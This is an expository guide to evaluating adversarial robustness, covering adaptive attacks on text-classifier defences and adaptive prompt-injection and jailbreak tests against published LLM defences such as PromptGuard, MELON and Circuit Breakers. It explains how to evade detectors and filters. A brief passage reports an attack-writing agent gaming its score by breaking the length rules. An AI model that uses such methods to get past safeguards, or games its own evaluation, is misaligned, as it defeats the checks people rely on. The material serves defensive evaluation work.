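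An exhaustive search determines whether any change allowed by the threat model fools the model on a given text, provided the model doesn't randomise its answers. It also shows how many successful attacks a greedy search misses. If greedy search fools the model on 90 of 200 short texts and exhaustive search on 120, greedy search has overstated accuracy under attack by 15 percentage points on this sample. The error may well be larger on long texts, where greedy search tries a smaller share of the possible changes.

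### Counting an input as robust only if it survives every attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input and also combining them, so that a text counts as robust only if no attack fools the model on it. In this invented example, three attacks run on the same ten texts under the same constraints. A tick means the model still answers correctly.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
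|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Worst case | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 30% |

Each attack alone suggests 60% accuracy, but an attacker who could try all three would leave the model with 30%. Write s(i, a) = 1 if text i survives attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

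(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ s(i, a) ≤ minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ s(i, a)

The left side is the per-input worst case, and the right side is the score under the best single attack. The two sides are equal only if one attack succeeds on every text where any attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues say they are often very close in practice, but their experience is with images.

Worst-case accuracy also settles comparisons in which each defence scores higher under a different attack. In the 2021 benchmark on AG News, FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training, had higher accuracy than the random-masking defence RanMASK under TextFooler (51.5% to 37.9%) but lower accuracy under BERT-Attack (41.8% to 49.5%). The published figures show only that worst-case accuracy is at most 41.8% for FreeLB++ and at most 37.9% for RanMASK, so they don't establish which is higher.

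Averaging accuracy over several attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, because adding a weak attack raises the average. Hou and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 41.3% for their adversarially trained model. Its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 27.6%, so its accuracy against the worst attack for each sentence can't be higher than that. It could in principle be zero, because the four attacks caused more errors in total than there were correctly classified sentences. Calculating the exact figure would require the results for individual sentences.

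Papers still commonly report a separate score for each attack. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for instance, defines accuracy under attack for each attack method.

All the attacks in a combined score must use the same threat model, because otherwise the loosest filter determines the result. Invalid rewrites also add up across attacks, so human annotators should check a sample of the combined successes.

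### Certified robustness as the bound from below

Attacks can only bring the score down towards R. Certificates approach R from the other side. If C is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and a certificate covers, then

C ≤ R ≤ adversarial accuracy

The other main certification method besides randomised smoothing is interval bound propagation, which certifies the model's own answer rather than the majority answer over many random versions of a text. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value of each vector coordinate across the permitted synonyms. It then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could reach. If the lowest possible margin at the output is above zero, no combination of permitted synonyms can change the label.

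The method is safe but often pessimistic. Suppose a tiny model computes the margin as 2x₁ − x₂ from a two-number word vector, which is (0.4, 0.2) for "tired" and (0.7, 0.9) for its only synonym, "worn". The margins are 0.6 and 0.5. Both are positive, so swapping the words doesn't change the prediction. Interval bounds, however, combine the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂ and get 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The proof fails because the bounds include the vector (0.4, 0.9), which belongs to neither word. Each further layer can loosen the bounds more in the same way.

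Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 40% and an adversarial accuracy of 65%. R then lies between them, and for a quarter of the texts the tester has neither a proof nor an adversarial example. The tester can't tell from a wide gap whether the attack is weak or the proof is loose, but exhaustive search on the short texts in the gap can help.

Both bounds must refer to the same model and the same permitted changes. According to *Searching for an Effective Defender*, every certified defence it covers except RanMASK assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. As with SAFER, an attack that uses a different synonym list may bring accuracy below C without contradicting the proof. If an attack that uses the same list does so, the certificate or the code is wrong, unless the small error rate that smoothing certificates allow explains the result.

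### Sampling error

Attacks are slow, so most evaluations use a sample of the test set. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 texts and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. With 500 texts it is 4.4 points, and with 100 it is 9.8. Liang and colleagues report success rates of 3.9% and 3.7% for two attacks on a sample of 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each figure has a margin of about 1.2 points, so the difference doesn't show which attack is stronger.

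The difference between two models at around 50%, each tested on its own 1,000 texts, has a margin of 4.4 points. Using the same texts for both is usually better. If b texts survive only on the first model and c only on the second, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 60, c = 30 and n = 1,000, the first model leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The same lead would have been within the margin of error if the models had been tested on separate samples.

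These margins don't account for M, which more test data doesn't reduce, or for the variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires several trained copies of the model.

### What to report

Naming the settings isn't always enough to make a result reproducible. Hoang and colleagues followed the 2021 benchmark's rules for altered words, candidates and queries, used the same software library, and also attacked 1,000 texts. Yet under TextFooler, undefended BERT kept 36.8% accuracy on AG News in their tests, compared with 19.1% in the benchmark. Sampling error can't explain a difference of almost 18 points. Their list of settings gives the word limit twice and omits the similarity threshold, so the threshold may have differed.

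A report that others can check should include:

- **The threat model.** This covers the attacker's goal and access, the limit on altered words, each similarity measure with its threshold, and whether the defender knew the candidate list.
- **The attack settings.** The software version belongs here, along with the search method, number of candidates, query cap, restarts and the score that guides the search. "Default settings" is too vague, because defaults can change.
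- **The seeds.** For training seeds, the mean and spread across models are the useful figures. For attack seeds, a text should count as fooled if any run succeeds, with fresh queries to confirm it if the model randomises its answers.
- **The curves.** Accuracy against queries and accuracy against the number of altered words show whether the search had finished and how sensitive the score is to the threat model.
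- **The code and the result for every text.** With the successful rewrites and the query counts, other researchers can add their own attacks and recompute the worst case.
- **The failed attempts.** An attack that found nothing new still tells readers what the evaluators tried and how much effort they put in. Leaving it out makes it impossible to tell a defence that withstood ten attacks from one that faced only two.

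## Designing an attack for a particular defence

An attack with a large budget and a thorough search can still fail because part of a defence interferes with one of the attack's steps. Evaluators therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence and alter to counter it, whereas a static attack stays the same for every defence.

### Why no fixed set of attacks is enough

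By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence for image classifiers also reported an adaptive attack on it, up from almost no one in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these evaluations were good enough. They examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They circumvented all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

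They needed no new techniques for this. The original evaluations contained ordinary mistakes, such as stopping a search after ten steps when it needed 250, or reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence.

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no free lunch" rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, a wrapper around a text classifier could recognise the one-word deletions that TextFooler uses to rank words and return random scores for them. TextFooler would mostly fail, although every finished adversarial example would still fool the model. An attacker who knew about the wrapper would rank words another way.

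Their main advice is to keep the attack simple and aim it at the assumption the defence depends on. One defence used three networks, random sampling, a detector and a score with four terms. Only one of the terms differed much between classes, and attacking that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. A simple attack is also easier to fix when it fails, because there are fewer possible causes.

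*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of systems in which language models act through software tools, reports that most evaluations of defences for these systems are still static.

### AutoAttack as a minimum standard

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, is the usual minimum test for image defences. It runs two gradient attacks with different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a random search that uses only the model's output scores. Its settings are fixed, so an evaluator cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to change its label.

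AutoAttack still finds errors that a single attack misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for eleven image classifiers, whose accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step gradient attack. The choice of attack can also change how models rank. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under the gradient attack but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

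But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and on two of those four it succeeded only partly, while a tailored attack succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. The public leaderboard RobustBench allows for such gaps by listing the best known accuracy of each defence beside the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

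No set of attacks on text models has the same standing. The nearest substitute is to run several attacks from the TextAttack library, using the margin instead of the probability, and combine their results for each input.

### A procedure for adapting an attack

The procedure below follows the way Tramèr and colleagues worked, with examples from their study.

1. List every part that an input passes through, and read the code as well as the paper. One defence reported 57% accuracy under attack. Its code contained a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing them and changing the loss brought accuracy below 20%.
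2. Write down what each part does to the search. It may hide differences between scores, add noise, undo edits or reject texts.
3. Replace or bypass any part that gives no usable signal. A gradient attack can run such a part normally and, when computing the gradient, pretend that the part returned its input unchanged. A score-based attack can read the logits before a rounding step. The replacement serves only the search, and the finished examples must fool the complete defence.
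4. Choose an objective whose success means a real failure. One defence had a separate detector for each class and accepted an input only if the detector for the predicted class agreed. The original attack raised the score of any wrong class's detector, including ones that had no say in the decision. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and then raised that class's detector score. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.
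5. Make one change at a time and measure its effect. Another original attack had added four loss terms together, so a failure could have had many causes.
6. Stop only when further effort yields nothing. On the defence with one detector per class, doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by just one more point. Tramèr and colleagues stopped there, without reaching zero.

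### A detector in front of the model

A detector is a second classifier that flags texts that look altered. If the system rejects flagged texts, an attack succeeds only when the detector accepts a text and the main classifier misclassifies it. An evaluation also has to report the share of unaltered texts that the detector flags, since no attack could succeed against a detector that flagged every text.

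Detectors look for a feature that is supposed to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary inputs, but often only the examples produced by existing attacks have it. One image detector flagged inputs whose logits changed unusually when it added noise, and its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that are either very close to the decision boundary or classified with abnormal confidence. They changed each image until its logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector's basic version then caught 17% of attacks, and it caught none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

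The same idea applies to text. Most word-substitution attacks return rewrites that only just fool the model, so an attack that continues until the model's confidence looks normal should be harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on original texts and on the output of four attacks. They then reran three of the attacks with the added constraint that the detector give each rewrite less than a 50% probability of being adversarial. On the MR film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 80.4% to 39.8%.

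Would it have been enough to run the ordinary attack and throw away the rewrites that the detector flags? Their figures allow an estimate, because they also report what share of each attack's ordinary output the detector caught. For TextFooler it was 81.8%, so filtering afterwards would leave a success rate of about

80.4% × (1 − 0.818) = 14.6%

| Attack on MR | Success, no detector | Share caught by detector | Success, filtered afterwards (estimate) | Success, detector as a constraint |
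|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.4% | 81.8% | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| DeepWordBug | 82.3% | 98.1% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 84.7% | 75.3% | 20.9% | 15.4% |

Filtering would have missed more than half of the undetected examples that TextFooler could find. An ordinary attack stops at the first rewrite that changes the label, so if the detector flags that rewrite, the attack doesn't try another. Across the three attacks and four datasets, using the detector as a constraint beat the estimate for filtering in ten of the twelve cases.

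BERT-Attack on MR is one of the two exceptions, probably because the constraint blocked partly altered texts that looked suspicious but would have led to an unsuspicious final text. A tester can run both versions of the attack on each text and count a success if either one fools the model.

A yes-or-no constraint also doesn't tell the attack which edits make a text less suspicious. A stronger search puts the detector into the objective. Let m be the classifier's margin for the correct class and d the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the text. The attack then minimises

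max(m, d)

This is below zero only if the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the text. The sum m + d would be a worse choice because it can be negative even when the detector flags the text. For example, m = −6 and d = 2 give −4. The attack needs the detector's logit rather than its probability because nearly all the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, which hides small improvements, as happens with an overconfident classifier.

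Wang and colleagues took the fall in success rates as evidence that language models are more robust than earlier attacks had suggested when the examples have to look natural. That depends on whether the detector learned to recognise unnatural text, but it was trained to recognise the output of four attacks, which isn't the same task.

Their results also point to a weakness in their own defence, which randomly rewrites a text only if the detector flags it and otherwise passes it to the classifier unchanged. An attacker who evades the detector therefore doesn't need to average over the randomness. The last column gives an estimate of TextFooler's effect in that case, calculated from the ordinary model's clean accuracy and the success rate under the constraint.

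| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, averaging attack | Accuracy, attack that avoids the detector (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 66.2% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| SST-2 | 72.3% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| IMDB | 89.2% | 87.3% | 53.7% |
| MNLI | 68.1% | 63.4% | 45.9% |

The estimate assumes that the classifier inside the defence is as easy to fool as an ordinary BERT model. It may be a little harder to fool, because its training included randomised texts. The 34-point gap on IMDB is still large, and it comes from targeting the detector instead of the randomness.

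### A component that restores words

Some defences try to undo an attack's edits before classification, for example by correcting spelling or replacing unusual words. The most common mistake in testing them is to make adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier and then apply the defence to the finished examples. One image defence did well on this kind of test, but when Tramèr and colleagues included the defence in the search, a typical attack had to change 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, back translation repaired many finished word substitutions but didn't protect the model when TextFooler and BERT-Attack searched against the defended model. It still raised accuracy on SST-2 under DeepWordBug from 19.8% to 58.0%, probably because a spelling checker corrected the typos first.

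A restoring step can also spoil the importance ranking. If the defence fills in the original word wherever PWWS or DeepWordBug has put an "unknown" token, every word appears to have no effect. Ranking the words by trying real replacements avoids this.

The attacker can next target the rule the defence uses to decide what to restore. According to *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), frequency-guided word substitution assumes that attacks tend to substitute words that were rare in the training data. The attacker can therefore restrict the candidates to words at least as common as the ones they replace. This shortens the candidate list, so the tester should start with a longer list.

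The restoring step can even help the attack succeed. Suppose the attacker misspells "tired" as "tird" in the review "Wooden actors slowly recite tired jokes". A reader would still understand it, but a spelling corrector might change it to "third", removing the most negative word in the sentence.

### Projection onto typical inputs

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) takes a more general approach, using a generative model to learn the region, called a manifold, where the vectors of ordinary texts lie. The defence moves each new text's vector onto this manifold before classifying it. It assumes that adversarial examples lie outside the manifold and that moving their vectors onto it restores the correct class.

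A score-based attack can stall when the defence projects several different edits to the same point, because the edits then get the same score and the search can't compare them. One possible fix is to choose an ordinary text from the other class and prefer edits that move the vector, before projection, closer to that text's vector. This distance usually changes with each edit even when the final score doesn't. If the altered text gets close enough, the projection should carry it to the wrong class.

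A gradient attack can treat the projection as if it returned its input unchanged, but the tester should check how closely the output matches the input. Tramèr and colleagues found that, in one image defence, a step meant to reconstruct a partly erased image returned it roughly unchanged. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend this way and removed most of its apparent robustness. Only an experiment would show how well the approach works on text.

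### An ensemble

An ensemble combines several classifiers, on the assumption that a text that fools one will rarely fool the others. If the ensemble returns only a majority vote, most edits leave the vote unchanged and give the search no guidance, so the attack should use the individual members' margins.

With three members and two classes, the vote is wrong exactly when the median of the three margins is below zero, so the median is the natural quantity to minimise. The average can be negative while the vote is still right. For example, margins of −5, 1 and 1 have an average of −1, but two of the three members are right. In practice, the average may be good enough. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the probabilities of a three-member ensemble, knowing that this objective was imperfect, and cut the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a larger pixel limit.

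They broke another ensemble, which had reported 48.4% accuracy, without any special objective at all:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating the second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

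The original evaluation had used several gradient attacks, but they were so similar that when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

### A worked audit

The defence in this example and its results are invented. The defence classifies film reviews in three stages. A normaliser replaces uncommon words with common synonyms, a detector rejects texts that look altered, and a classifier labels the rest. The classifier's training included gradient normalisation, which tends to make models overconfident. The system accepts and correctly labels 86% of 1,000 unaltered reviews.

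The system's designers report 54% accuracy under TextFooler with default settings, about the same as Raina and colleagues measured for a model they had changed only by making it overconfident. An attack succeeds if the system accepts the rewritten review and gives it the wrong label. The auditor first reproduces the 54%, and keeps the designers' limits on altered words and similarity throughout.

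In the attack's log, 91% of the importance scores are tied, so the auditor switches from probabilities to margins. The auditor then finds from the new attack's log that the normaliser undoes four in ten of the chosen replacements, and so uses a longer list of candidates, restricted to common words. In many of the remaining failures, the classifier gives the wrong label but the detector flags the input, so the auditor adds the detector's logit to the objective. The auditor expands the search itself only after making these changes.

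| Change | Accuracy with this and all earlier changes | Drop in points | Accuracy under the final attack without this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins instead of probabilities | 37% | 17 | 46% |
| Common words only, from a longer list | 31% | 6 | 21% |
| Detector's logit in the objective | 22% | 9 | 29% |
| Beam search with eight texts | 18% | 4 | 20% |
| Five restarts | 17% | 1 | 18% |

Doubling the beam and the restarts fools only two more reviews out of 1,000, so the auditor stops at 17%.

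The last column is included because the drop from each change depends on the order of the changes. If the auditor had started with the change for the detector, accuracy would have fallen only from 54% to 52%, because the search rarely reached a wrong label in the first place, and the auditor might have concluded that the detector was sound. But removing that change from the final attack raises accuracy by 12 points.

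The auditor also needs a control, in this case an ordinary classifier without the normaliser or detector. Its accuracy is 18% under default TextFooler and 15% under the strengthened search. The defence's gain over the control falls from 36 points under the default attack to two under the strengthened search.

### Objections to adaptive attacks

If each defence faces its own attack, a difference in scores may come from the attacks rather than the defences. Using one fixed attack doesn't solve this problem, because it favours whichever defence disrupts it most. Evaluators can keep the limits, the budget and the procedure the same for every defence while adapting the attack itself. *APEX* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, optimises each attack separately against every defence and then fixes the result for the final measurement. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual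 Prompt Injection* (2026) also refines its attacks for each defence.

In *RATION* (2026), the researchers optimised their attacks against their own defence and reused them on competing defences. They acknowledge that this may understate how vulnerable the competing defences are. Attacks on text classifiers take little compute, so a tester can run every attack on every defence, including attacks developed against other defences, and report the worst result for each.

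The score also depends on the evaluator's skill, which is another reason to treat it as an upper bound on robustness. Evaluators can partly check whether an attack works by planting a known adversarial example, as Zimmermann and colleagues do. Automation may also help. *AttackPilot* (2025) describes an AI agent that adapts its attacks to query limits and adversarial training, but it has not yet been tested with non-expert users.

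Critics also say that adaptive attacks assume too much knowledge, since a real attacker may never see the code. The usual reply is that secrets leak and attackers can learn a lot from queries. Designers who believe that secrecy helps can also report a result for an attacker who knows less, as long as it doesn't replace the adaptive result. One image defence had 63.4% accuracy against an attacker unaware of it and about 57% in its designers' adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same model without the defence, so nearly all of the defence's benefit depended on the attacker not knowing about it or on the attack being weak.

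Some of the disagreement arises because "adaptive" has two meanings. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know the defence, from "iterative-adaptive" attacks, which change from one query to the next. TextFooler is iterative-adaptive because it responds to the model's scores at every step, but it becomes defence-adaptive only when someone alters it for a particular defence.

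### AI agents that build attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate a defence comprehensively. The search was already automatic, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms break image defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. But a person still had to work out what the algorithm should search for. AI agents can now read a defence's code and write an attack for it, so that step may be automated too.

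*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents design attacks against 75 implementations of image defences. Twenty-four are clean versions written as teaching exercises, and 51 are researchers' own code or other people's versions of it. An agent breaks a defence if its attack cuts accuracy to less than half the original value.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
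|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the agents worked in four steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran 31 of the 51 real defences, computed gradients through 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and made a many-step attack work on 11. It therefore failed on more than half of the defences before it could attack them, mostly because their code was awkward to work with. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, and the agents never found the right repair when a defence masked its gradients. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

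These figures date from 2025, and models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so current agents would probably break more defences. Text defences might also be easier to attack because a score-based attack needs a working copy of the defence but no gradients, which removes the step at which attacks on nine of the 31 running defences failed.

Later work has moved on to language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 published attack algorithms wrote new ones that outperformed all of them, mostly by recombining existing ideas. The researchers argue that any new defence should at least withstand such agents. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) likewise reports that attacks discovered by an automated researcher succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest conventional search.

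One of the Claudini agents ran out of real improvements and began to game its score, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. A tester who uses an agent should therefore check the finished examples with separate code that the agent can't change. That code should check every limit on the edits and the label that the complete defence gives each example.

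## Evaluating defences of large language models

A large language model (LLM) writes text in reply to a prompt, and many products also let it use software tools, for example to send email. Evaluations of LLM defences usually cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its designer wants it to refuse, such as giving instructions for serious harm. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by placing instructions in material that the model reads while working for that user, such as a web page or a calendar entry.

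Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a jailbreak as a transformation T of a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse. The attack succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

The judge, which may be a person or a program, compares the model's answer with the original request. It doesn't see the rewritten prompt, because the rewriting may hide what the attacker wants.

### What changes from text classifiers

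An attack on a film-review classifier with two labels succeeds if it makes the classifier choose the wrong one. Whether a jailbreak has worked is partly a matter of judgement, because an LLM's reply can fall anywhere between refusal and full compliance. Prompt injection is often easier to score. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses simulated email, chat and travel tools, a program checks whether the model carried out the attacker's task.

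There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may write. A synonym attack has to preserve a review's meaning, whereas a jailbreak can be any text that produces the harmful answer. For prompt injection, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker control only one passage that the model will read, but doesn't limit its wording.

Harmful requests have no correct label, so the attack success rate is the share of requests or scenarios in which the attack works. Evaluators report utility instead of clean accuracy, where utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes. A system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would complete no ordinary tasks.

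Gradient attacks on LLMs are unreliable and take a lot of computation. The best-known one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a string of 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. Small changes in wording can change an LLM's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, so the gradient is a poor guide. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

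### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. They used four kinds of attacker. Each proposes attack texts, scores the system's responses, selects the most promising attempts, and updates its approach for the next round.

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they ran on only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that they trained on the scores of its own earlier attempts.
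- The search attacker kept a pool of texts for a language model to revise, and could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work and checked the successes by hand. The table gives the highest automated result they describe for each defence. The figures for the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model.

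| Group | Idea | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Fine-tuning against known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector screens the text | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

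Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. Knowledge of the defence raised the search attack's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's own test procedure and used several benchmarks. Unlike the others, the figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

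Their AgentDojo results are easier to interpret because they include the same models without a defence:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Utility with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
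| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Every static attack failed against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence. Testing a new defence on this model with those attacks would therefore have given an attack success rate of 0%, even if the defence did nothing.

PIGuard is the clearest exception to the general failure. The benchmark subset has 80 scenarios, which gives the search's 71% success rate a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the rate was below 100%. With PIGuard, the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Protect AI's detector reduced utility by the same amount, yet the search still succeeded 90% of the time, so blocking ordinary work can't be the whole reason for PIGuard's better result.

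Spotlighting also seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, by 28 points, but this benefit may not last under a stronger attack. The search ran only once per scenario, its results vary a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

### People against automated search

On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, the search succeeded in 69% and people collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human result is a worst case over many attackers, usually a few hundred per scenario, whereas the search had one attempt. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

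The comparison supports using both kinds of attacker, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats the automated search. The comparison is also a year old, and the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise its texts, so a current model might well do better.

Counting successful submissions instead of broken scenarios gives very different results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the protected model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% with no defence. A detector that only blocks text is very unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted an attack that worked. The share of successful submissions is therefore a poor measure of a defence.

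### Re-evaluations in 2026

Later studies have made adaptive testing cheaper and extended it to other defences. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark that adapts prompt injections to each system. A language model revises the injection for six rounds, knowing only how often each version worked. They tested ten defences on five models. These are some of their results for GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Success rate, static attack | Success rate, adaptive attack |
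|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With PIGuard, the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only to 4.6% under the adaptive attack. On GPT-4o mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without any defence, and PIGuard stopped almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against some weak defences, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one because Ma and colleagues required every new injection to differ from the known ones it started from.

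The mix of tasks also affects the score. On GPT-4o mini, the attack on PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user fully specified the task, but in 54.2% when the user let a document determine the action. A benchmark with mostly precise requests would therefore make PIGuard look much safer than one with mostly vague requests.

Other studies also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average success rate across defences on Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others, so even a varied set of static tests may not be enough if they all come from one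 source.

The best results come from defences that restrict what the system can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time in every category of task. But their attacker was fairly weak, with six rounds and no knowledge of the defence, and several of them had also designed ROPE. Nasr and colleagues had left out one family of these defences, in which the model fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text, because attacks on them would fail by design in most of the scenarios they had selected. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for this kind of defence with an attacker who knows the defence's rules, and says that nobody yet knew whether the defences would hold.

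*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to make more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this result would put the leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, but successive attempts in an adaptive search resemble one another, so the evidence for such a low rate is weaker.

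### Why the original results were too optimistic

Static test sets, small attack budgets, poor objectives and masked gradients could each make a defence look stronger than it is. The evidence that static test sets do this is direct, because the studies above ran static and adaptive attacks on the same defence with the same model.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows how a poor objective can weaken an attack. JBShield is a defence that checks the model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. Its designers had tried an attack with a modified objective and reported a success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar kept GCG's search procedure but chose an objective better suited to the defence. Across five settings on Llama-3-8B, their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. They then proposed their own defence, which their strongest attack beat only 7% of the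 time, using 13 times as much computation. Because they designed both the defence and the attack, the 7% figure needs an independent test.

The effect of small budgets is harder to isolate because Nasr and colleagues changed the attack and the budget together. In their AgentDojo results, the median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most runs levelled off after 100 to 200. Many defences would therefore have failed under an adaptive attack with a fairly small budget, which suggests that the lack of adaptation mattered more than the lack of computing power.

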